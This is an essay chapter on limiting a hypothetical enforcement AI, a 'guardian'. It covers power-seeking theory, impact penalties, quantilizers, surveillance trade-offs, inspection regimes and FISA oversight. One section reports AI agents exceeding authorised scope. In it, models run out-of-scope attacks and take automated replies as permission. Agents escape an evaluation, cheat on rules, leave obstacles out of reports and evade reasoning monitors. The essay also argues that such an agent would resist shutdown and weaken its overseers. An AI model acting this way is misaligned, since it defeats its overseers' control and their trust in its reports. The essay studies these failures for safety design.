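The AI would gain from surveillance, because it can't stop a violation it doesn't know about. A camera in every storeroom or a microphone in every kitchen would slightly lower the expected number of violations. More robots would also help it reach people sooner, and there is no obvious point at which another robot would be useless.

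Other powerful institutions would obstruct the guardian. A rival might tolerate something the guardian would have stopped. An adjudicator who refused it permission to enter a building might leave somebody locked inside. If its owners switched it off, violations it could have prevented would go ahead. The guardian would therefore have a reason to weaken all of them, even if it did not value power for its own sake.

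The guardian might also have an incentive to reduce the number of communities. It could bring violations of the exit right to zero by dissolving every closed community, since nobody could then be trapped in one, but this would end the pluralism that the framework was meant to protect.

A guardian that only responds to requests gains much less from any of this, because unreported violations don't count against it. But its engineers could still recreate the problem by grading it on the share of requests it resolves, since it could then raise its grade by discouraging people with difficult cases from calling. They would need to grade it on whether it followed the steps, even when following them leaves Ruth in the storeroom.

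### What the power-seeking theorems prove

AI researchers have long suspected that very capable agents would seek power whatever their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

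They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the most reward that an agent starting in state s could expect to collect, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, which the agent gets whatever it does. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

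Suppose rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Here "most" means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer.

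For example, suppose the guardian can either accept shutdown, which is permanent, or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. It cares only about where it ends up, and all four states have different rewards. Shutdown has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues conclude that, in situations like this, agents maximising their average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

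The theorems concern optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They also require symmetries, in which the larger set of options contains something like a copy of the smaller set. Real AI systems see only part of the world, and their training rarely makes them optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some of the theory to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but have not proved it. They also conjecture, without proving it, that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They give an example of a world in which seeking power is not the best way to achieve most goals.

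The theorems also count every shuffled goal equally, while engineers choose a goal on purpose. In the example, shutdown is still best in one arrangement out of four, and engineers could aim for that one. Turner and colleagues accept this point but warn that goals without bad power-seeking may be hard to specify. "Minimise violations" is unlikely to be such a goal, because a guardian that has been switched off can't prevent violations.

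### Limiting actions, impact and effort

The exit clause relies on action limits, which specify what the guardian may physically do. These are easy for communities to read and for an adjudicator to check, but they leave loopholes. The clause lets the guardian ask a community to release someone, so it could ask thousands of times a day through a loudspeaker. It must not leave sensors behind, but it could persuade a neighbour to carry a phone. Drafters can close each loophole once they notice it, but if the guardian's training rewards results, it will tend to find others.

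Action limits also need to account for risk. Forcing a door always carries some chance of injuring the person behind it. If the guardian may never take such a chance, it can never force a door, but if it may take a chance of up to 1 percent per entry, it could injure about a hundred people over ten thousand entries. The mandate therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as a limit for each entry.

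Another approach, the impact penalty, lowers the guardian's score for its task according to how much it changes the world compared with doing nothing. Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a version called attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. This penalises gains in power. A guardian that kept control of a village's phone network after a rescue, for example, would lose points because it could achieve many more goals than before.

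The engineers still have to choose the size of the penalty. If it is too small, it changes nothing, and if it is too large, the guardian stays in its depot. Measuring impact against doing nothing also works badly for an enforcer whose presence deters invasions. If an army would cross the border as soon as the guardian stopped patrolling, keeping the peace counts as an enormous impact. Some versions would also penalise the guardian when the exit right works as intended. If Ruth's departure would inspire twenty other people to leave, the guardian would have a reason not to help her go, or to talk the others out of following her.

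Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, proposed quantilizers in 2016 as an alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest score. A quantilizer works in three steps:

1. Start with a probability distribution P over actions that people consider fairly safe, such as what trained human rescuers would do.
2. Rank the actions by expected score and keep the best ones, until they make up a fraction q of P's total probability.
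3. Choose at random among these, in proportion to their probabilities under P.

If q is 0.1, the guardian picks at random from the best tenth of what the rescuers might do. It is ten times (1/q) as likely as the rescuers to take any given action in that tenth, so the expected harm is at most ten times what they would cause. If the rescuers would burn down a village in one rescue out of 10,000, the guardian would do so in at most one out of 1,000.

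This guarantee depends on having a safe P. Nobody has ever enforced a framework against the whole world, so there are no human examples of much of the guardian's work. If the rescuers were prejudiced against a sect, the guardian could inherit the prejudice. The risk also accumulates. Over 10,000 rescues, the guarantee would allow an average of ten burnt villages. A larger q gives a stronger guarantee but makes the guardian less likely to do better than the rescuers it learned from.

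Engineers can also give the guardian bounded tasks, which it can finish with limited time and effort. "Bring Ruth to her new home within thirty days" gives the guardian much less reason to accumulate power than "protect everyone's freedom to leave". But a guardian that tries to make success as likely as possible may never consider the task finished. It could raise the chance of a safe journey from 99.9 to 99.99 percent by arresting the elders and guarding the road. Engineers therefore have to specify how much certainty is enough. Keeping the peace is harder to bound because it is never finished. Drafters can split it into short assignments, but somebody other than the guardian has to decide whether to renew them.

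### Protecting boundaries

David Dalrymple, who has led a British government programme on safety guarantees for AI, has suggested building an AI's safety rules around boundaries. He draws on work by Andrew Critch, one of Turner's co-authors. A living thing maintains a boundary between itself and the world and controls much of what passes through it. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and a mind, and a community may have a wall and a gate. An AI that respected these boundaries would influence what is inside them only through channels that the person or group had opened. If researchers could express this mathematically, they might check an AI's plans against it without first defining everything that makes a life go well.

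This suits a pluralist framework, which also protects people's control over their own affairs without telling them how to live. But a framework's boundaries are nested, with Ruth's inside her community's. The elders have violated Ruth's boundary, and the guardian has to cross the community's to free her. The mathematics can't determine which boundary should take priority. The framework gives priority to the harm floor and the exit right, so the engineers would have to build that priority into the definition.

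Persuasion also makes boundaries hard to define. The elders have spent Daniel's whole life influencing what he believes, through channels he never chose to open. If that violates his boundary, so does most child-rearing. If the engineers told the guardian to minimise boundary violations around the world, they would recreate the hostage problem.

### Obeying the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their owners order them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes out of loyalty to their owners. The proposal matters most where an AI replaces officials. A ruler who wants to imprison his opponents has always needed people to carry out the arrests, and some might refuse, but with AI henchmen he would not need anyone else to agree.

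For a guardian, the mandate would be part of the law. If the great powers ordered it to seize a dissident, it would look for the article that allowed this and refuse if there was none. It would treat the law as a constraint on its own conduct, which is different from having a goal of making everyone else obey. An AI with that goal could have all the incentives of a minimising guardian.

But the proposal needs a law that the guardian can follow, and the laws conflict. The elders' law forbids outsiders to enter, the framework requires the guardian to enter in some cases, and a country that never signed recognises only its own law. Someone has to decide which law takes priority and how to interpret it when lawyers disagree. A guardian that always obeys the law also depends on the judgment of the people who can change it. If the great powers lawfully amended the mandate to allow the dissident's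 arrest, the guardian would carry out the arrest.

### Whether a limited guardian is easier to build

Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection, that a safe Nanny needs most of what a safe unlimited AI needs, applies to all of these remedies. Whichever ones the engineers choose, the guardian, like an unlimited one, has to understand what the drafters meant by a word like "restrain", act on that meaning even when a different reading would improve its score, continue to do so as it learns, and report truthfully what it did.

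An unlimited guardian would also need a reliable account of what is good for everyone. The limited one only has to determine whether Ruth asked to go to the capital and whether somebody is stopping her, not whether she will be happier there. The limited guardian is therefore easier to specify, but the two still have engineering problems in common.

The objection is strongest against a guardian with strategic weapons, because one misunderstanding could be fatal. An escort service that misunderstood its instructions could still do serious harm, but its owners would probably survive to correct it. That is another reason to keep the two jobs in separate systems.

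### What developers require of today's systems

No developer has trained a guardian, but AI agents already carry out long tasks with little supervision, so developers have had to write limits for them. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, requires them to act only within an agreed scope. The scope covers which intermediate goals a model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, what resources it may use, and when it must stop or check in. A model may not widen this scope or adopt goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources, or acting as an enforcer of laws or morality. A guardian would be an enforcer by design, so its developers would have to authorise the enforcement without weakening the other limits.

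Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on judgement, but it includes a short list of things Claude must never do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. These rules are side constraints in almost exactly Nozick's sense. They restrict Claude's own actions and do not make it responsible for preventing biological attacks, so Claude can always obey all of them by refusing to act. Claude must follow a rule even when doing so would lead to retraining that makes it break that rule later, which is the same predicament the guardian faces with its engineers.

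The constitution also asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people it answers to have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. This rule would close some loopholes in an action limit, since no adjudicator would approve of four thousand requests a day. But the guardian would have to guess what the adjudicator would say, so the mandate should require it to ask the adjudicator before doing anything serious.

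### How well today's systems stay in scope

In recent tests, some AI systems have gone beyond their authorised scope. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on targets outside the scope of the test in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The institute had switched off safeguards designed to block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

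AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. A closed list is supposed to rule out both excuses, but an AI may not treat it as closed.

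Before an attack, Astra would often request permission, and an automatic message would tell it to decide as it thought best. Astra sometimes took this reply as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A guardian's instructions should therefore say that permission counts only if it comes from the adjudicator and names the specific action.

OpenAI's own tests gave contrary results. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI based the test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both sets of results could be right, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of overreach and still commit another.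 OpenAI later added a caveat to its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Unclear instructions explain some failures. Also in July 2026, AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained line of activity. The agents had live internet access, but OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use it. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the real internet. A guardian could make the same kind of error if its records listed an inhabited house as empty.

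Clear rules have not solved the problem either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which each task had clear rules. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around them, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs.

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*).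 A guardian's engineers would face the same difficulty. If they train it to give up at the first locked gate, it will be useless to Ruth, but if they train it never to give up, it may not stop when the adjudicator's permission runs out.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that it performs similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, and in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It has also become better at breaking into computer systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it broke into AISI's most difficult simulated network in all twelve attempts.

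Drafters should build limits into the guardian's equipment wherever they can, rather than rely on instructions. An escort robot without weapons is much less likely to kill anyone, however it interprets the clause on lethal force. Likewise, a guardian can't misuse recordings if its equipment is unable to make them.

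## Setting what the guardian may watch

A guardian with no sensors could not learn that anybody needed help. Drafters have to decide which sensors it gets, where it may point them and who may see the results. Some rules of a pluralist framework need much more watching than others, so a general power to observe would let the guardian watch far more than most of its jobs require.

### How much each rule needs

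Preparations for an invasion are easy to see from outside because armies need tanks, fuel and field hospitals. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, satellite companies published photographs of troops massing near the border. The photographs did not show whether Russia would attack, and many people thought it was bluffing. But a guardian that begins by warning the army off doesn't need to know whether it will attack, so it can watch from orbit without listening to private conversations. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman calls surveillance easy for threats like this and a little trickier for bioterrorism.

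A satellite can't show that Ruth wants to leave her community, but she can tell the guardian if it gives her a safe way to do so. One solution is a private booth that every adult visits for five minutes a month, whether or not they have anything to report. The elders would learn nothing from seeing Ruth go in, whereas they would if they saw her pick up a telephone in the village square. If they locked her in the storeroom and she missed a visit, the guardian would have a reason to ask to speak to her.

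Hidden abuse is much harder. A four-year-old whose father beats her in the kitchen can't use the booth. Only a camera would reliably catch him, and catching every such father would require a camera in every kitchen, including the great majority where nobody hits anyone. Most countries accept that they will miss some cases and rely on teachers, doctors and neighbours to notice the bruises. A mandate could do something similar by requiring every child to see a doctor from outside the community, alone, twice a year. Some abuse would still go unnoticed. The mandate should state that this gap is accepted, so that the guardian cannot treat it as an oversight to correct.

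A ban on weapons can't rely on complaints, because the first complaint may come after an attack. It needs inspections, which can leave most people alone if the weapon requires something scarce, such as enriched uranium or thousands of AI chips. If anybody could make the weapon from household items, inspectors would have to watch people instead.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom considers that last possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

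Bostrom's main example changes the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. Confiscating all the glass would have been impossible, and if the government had banned physics, some students would have guessed why.

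The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
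- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have very diverse motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

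If a black ball turns up, punishment won't be enough, because it doesn't deter the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may belong to this group. In a world of ten billion, that would be at least 10,000 people who might destroy a city, and the police would have to stop each of them before they finished preparing.

### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what this might take. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive. If they detect something suspicious, they pass the feed to an officer at a "patriot monitoring station", who may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. People may take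 off the tag only where other sensors can see them, as in most buildings.

Bostrom estimates that a worldwide surveillance system costing about $140 per person each year would take less than 1 percent of global output. He also thinks it might have to exist before anyone needed it, because a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon the next, leaving no time to build the system. Societies could build it in advance and leave most of its powers unused, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism" and that somebody might start using those powers.

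Bostrom has since told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", and that is accurate. The paper says surveillance would protect against a wide range of black balls, but leaves open whether the protection outweighs the drawbacks. Bostrom lists several drawbacks himself. Despots could use the system to put down rebellions, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everybody. People who think everything they do is on the record might also become bland and cautious. That would be particularly bad for a pluralist framework, which exists so that people can live in ways their neighbours find strange.

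AI could replace the people who watch a population for its ruler, as well as those who carry out his arrests. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI surveillance could let a very small group control a population without enlisting millions of willing officials. It therefore considers intense surveillance a dangerous overcorrection to the risks of AI.

Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the would-be destroyers of civilization. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, but the worry is reasonable.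 Bostrom takes the number of would-be destroyers as given in his calculation, and a surveillance device that everyone had to wear around their neck could increase it.

Ćirković would rather control dangerous technology at its source. He compares Bostrom to a driver who wants to monitor every part of the car because he knows nothing about engines, whereas a mechanic would know which parts tend to fail. Researchers could similarly map possible technologies and identify the catastrophic ones before anyone invented them. But such a map would be dangerous to own. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that knowing a simple recipe for mass destruction exists may be almost enough for somebody to find it.

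Nielsen also contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such recipes are extremely unlikely to turn up even if nobody strengthens policing. He treats the two as ends of a continuum, and the world's position on it depends partly on things people can change. For example, whether a germ causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets. A commenter discussing *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* similarly argued that vaccines and other defensive technology, of the kind Buterin favours, could make mass surveillance unnecessary against a biological black ball. Bostrom would agree that some vulnerabilities have narrower remedies, but he argues that surveillance might be the only *general* remedy, including for threats nobody has thought of yet. That generality makes his argument a poor basis for a written mandate, which has to specify what the guardian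 is looking for.

### Looking for ten plots among ten billion people

Universal surveillance also has a statistical problem. Suppose ten people in a world of ten billion are each preparing a catastrophic attack, and the guardian screens everybody. Its test detects 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent people, which would be extraordinarily good for a test of intent.

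The test catches nearly all ten plotters, but it also flags 0.1 percent of the ten billion innocent people, or about ten million. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is therefore about one in a million.

Now suppose that five of the ten plots pass through one of 50,000 licensed facilities, such as laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the guardian screens only those, with a test of the same accuracy:

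| | Everybody | Licensed facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number screened | 10 billion | 50,000 |
| Plots within reach | 10 | 5 |
| Genuine alarms | about 10 | about 5 |
| False alarms | about 10 million | about 50 |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 1 in a million | 1 in 11 |
| Plots outside the screen | 0 | 5 |

Inspectors could visit 55 facilities in a few weeks, but nobody could properly investigate ten million people, so the guardian would be under pressure to act on the alarms alone. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Acting on this test's alarms would mean locking up a million for every plotter. The test's false-alarm rate would have to be ten thousand times lower to reduce that to a hundred.

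A defender of universal screening could reply that nobody would act on a single test. If the tests made unrelated mistakes, a second test with the same accuracy would reduce ten million false alarms to ten thousand, and a third would reduce them to ten. But if the first test flags a chemistry teacher because she buys solvents and works late, the second probably will too. Each further test also means examining the private lives of the people the previous one flagged.

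The narrower screen misses five plots. If each would kill a few hundred people, accepting that risk may be justified to protect everyone's privacy, as it is with ordinary crime. If each could end civilization, it obviously isn't justified, but universal screening isn't good enough either. With ten plotters and 99 percent detection, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 percent. With Bostrom's 10,000 plotters, about a hundred would get through. Only near-perfect detection would help against a true black ball, and the guardian would do better to look for a way to make the weapon less effective.

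### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

Inspectors already enforce some bans by monitoring materials and sites. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors measure the material, compare it with the country's accounts, and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice in time if a country diverts enough for a bomb, which the agency puts at about eight kilograms of plutonium.

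This works for material that a country declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, with some of the work at a site they had regularly visited. In response, the agency approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts and some kinds of research. Inspectors can visit at a day's notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site, and take samples that reveal tiny traces of uranium.

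The protocol also bars inspectors from checking a country's declarations mechanically or systematically, and it lets the country hide commercial secrets as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. These limits are a good model for a guardian, although countries can decline the protocol or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. It may cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. A council of members can stop an abusive request, but only if three-quarters of the council votes against it within twelve hours.

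In the treaty's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though some accused others of cheating. An accuser might have to reveal its sources, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and could expect a challenge in return. A guardian would have much less to fear from any of this and might request too many inspections, so its mandate needs to limit them. For example, it might get ten challenges a year and lose one from the next year's allowance whenever an inspection finds nothing.

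### Counting AI chips

A ban on building rival guardians would need similar inspections for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is the most detailed recent proposal. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

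Inspectors can find the chips used to train AI, though they can't see the computation itself. Training an advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Members would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

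If each chip performs half a quadrillion useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of sixteen would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. A cheat could therefore do some training that needs approval, but would struggle to finish a forbidden run before somebody noticed.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the monitored chips were doing, because the agreement still lets people run existing AI models. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors physical access to the chips, and later build tamper-resistant checks into them. The Chip Security Act, a less demanding bill that US senators introduced in 2025, called for exported chips to verify their location, which would help show whether a chip had been smuggled but not what it was computing.

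A limit on training computation that is safe one year may be too high a few years later, because people keep finding ways to train better AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training. This research is much harder to inspect than a warehouse of chips, because it may be only an idea in somebody's notebook. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and acknowledge that their agreement creates some routes to authoritarianism, though fewer, in their view, than the current race does. A guardian's mandate should treat monitoring chips and monitoring research as separate powers, so that granting the first doesn't also grant the second.

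### Limiting what happens to the recordings

Even narrow inspections reveal things unrelated to their purpose. An inspector who looks for germs in a monastery's infirmary will learn which monks are ill. A purpose limit forbids the guardian to use information for anything except the task it was collected for. The exit clause contains such a limit, but the limit by itself is only a promise about how the guardian will behave.

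Bostrom suggests strengthening such promises with "structured transparency". The system would run only if several independent parties gave permission, and each decision-maker would see only what she legitimately needed, with names and other details removed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that is both effective and fairly hard to misuse, but says further study is needed on whether anyone could achieve it in practice.

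Cryptography can do some of this already. Engineers can split the key to an encrypted recording among five communities so that any three, but no fewer, can open it. Cryptography also lets people compare secrets without revealing them. SecureDNA, a non-profit service, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences using encryption that hides the order from the service and the list from the customer. This fits Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everybody, so that people don't need their own machines.

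But cryptography protects only the data that enters the system. It can't show that a camera isn't also sending its footage somewhere else. The communities that hold the keys may also agree to misuse them, especially against a sect they all dislike, and a guardian that can overpower every community might take the keys. The keys are safest when the guardian would have little use for the recordings they protect.

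### An inspector that forgets

One of Neyman's readers proposed a more radical solution for self-replicating weapons such as engineered germs. Police need a specific reason to search a house because they enforce many laws and might find evidence of any crime. An inspector that enforced a single ban could search more widely if it never revealed anything else. Human inspectors can't reliably do this because they remember what they see, but the owners of an AI inspector could erase its memory after each search and keep only its report on the banned weapon.

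This would be much better for the monastery. The inspector could open every cupboard in the infirmary, answer yes or no to whether it contained forbidden germs, and forget the monks' illnesses. A single yes or no is too short to contain anyone's medical records. The question would have to stay the same each time, because a guardian that could choose a new one for every visit might learn a great deal from twenty answers.

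Another reader replied that a claim to be searching only for bioweapons is "untrustworthy by default", and that even an honest programme sets a precedent that people will want to use for other things. The reader thought a sufficiently transparent AI might reduce the problem. But it is also hard for outsiders to confirm the erasure. Monks who watch a technician delete a file can't see whether he copied it first, and no test of the inspector can reveal a copy kept somewhere else.

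The monks would be safer if they destroyed the inspector's computer themselves before it left the building. Then they would only have to check that it hadn't sent anything out, which they could do by running it in a room that blocks radio signals. Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem. Britain and Norway, for example, developed a device that measures the plutonium in a sealed container but shows only a red or green light, to protect the weapon's design. The weapon's owner has to trust that the device isn't leaking secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The monks could hire someone to examine the computer's chips if they can't do it themselves.

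### Phone records under Section 215

The United States has tested purpose limits on a large scale. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, and Section 215 of the act let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. From 2006, a secret court approved orders that made phone companies hand over their customers' call records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The government used the same aggregation reasoning that had let Congress regulate one farmer's wheat, arguing that all the records were relevant because some terrorist's calls were probably among them.

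The National Security Agency was supposed to search the records only for numbers it had reason to link to terrorism. In 2009 it admitted to the court that it had been automatically comparing new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard.

The public learned of the programme in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The next year, a government oversight board reported that it had seen no evidence of bad faith. It also reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the bulk collection, and Congress ended it.

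The limit on purpose worked better than the limit on quantity. Officials do seem to have been looking for terrorists, but they read the word "relevant" so broadly that it excluded almost nothing. A guardian's mandate should therefore limit what it may collect, as well as what it may use the information for.

### FBI searches under Section 702

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let American agencies collect the electronic communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. According to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*, the surveillance court approves the categories of information and the procedures for up to a year, and the government then chooses its targets. When an American emails a target, the agencies can collect those emails too, and the FBI can search the collection for her messages.

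Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes advocates at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who say that a temporary counterterrorism power has spread to drugs and cybersecurity and become a tool of domestic surveillance. The law has always covered foreign intelligence in general, so its use for drugs and cybersecurity may reflect its broad purpose more than a departure from it. Its defenders are proud of this range. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) quotes a former NSA lawyer who credits it with helping to stop terrorist attacks, trace fentanyl ingredients, respond to ransomware and disrupt kidnappings. A collection built for one purpose acquires others because each new use, like these, is easy to defend.

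The searches of Americans are harder to defend. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports on a letter in which more than two dozen civil-liberties groups say that officials have abused the power by spying on protesters of the left and right, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2024, Congress made the FBI get approval for such searches, write down its reasons and keep records.

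The new rules depended on what counted as a search. On 17 March 2026, the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without following those rules. The ruling is still secret, so the details come from news reports. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays a New York Times report that the court considered narrowing a set of results to one American's messages a search, and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* adds that the agencies hadn't logged these filtered results as searches, so neither the audits nor the annual count included them.

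Eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9 percent. The Justice Department's inspector general had found a similar rate, 98.6 percent, for the year to April 2025, but he also found the FBI's auditing office understaffed and could not conclude that its problems were entirely in the past. A compliance rate doesn't cover searches that nobody logged. A guardian's storage should therefore log every time anything reads a recording, whether the guardian calls it a search, a filter or routine maintenance.

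Outsiders have had trouble checking the record too. The law required the government to publish the March ruling or a summary by 13 September, but it still had not done so in late October. Tuccille (2026), in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*, notes that the federal privacy oversight board's status has been unsettled since President Trump dismissed its Democratic members, and that the FBI has identified 39,650 pages that may concern its failures to comply. Trump demanded in 2024 that Congress "KILL FISA", but after returning to office he asked for an extension without changes. Some members of Congress also switched sides when the administration changed. A community that trusts the guardian's present supervisors should ask whether it would accept the same powers under their opponents.

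Congress had set Section 702 to expire, and it lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Democrats refused to extend it under Trump's choice of acting intelligence chief. But collection continued, because the court's March order authorised it for another year. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that in November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a prompt renewal, in case internet companies stopped cooperating. Congress has until about 17 March 2027 to renew the power before the existing orders run out.

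A mandate can avoid this by requiring expiry dates to be built into the equipment, so that a sensor stops sending data when the communities' permission ends. The complaint booths should be an exception, because otherwise a community that wanted to keep Ruth could let the permission for her booth run out.

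## Separating the judge from the enforcer

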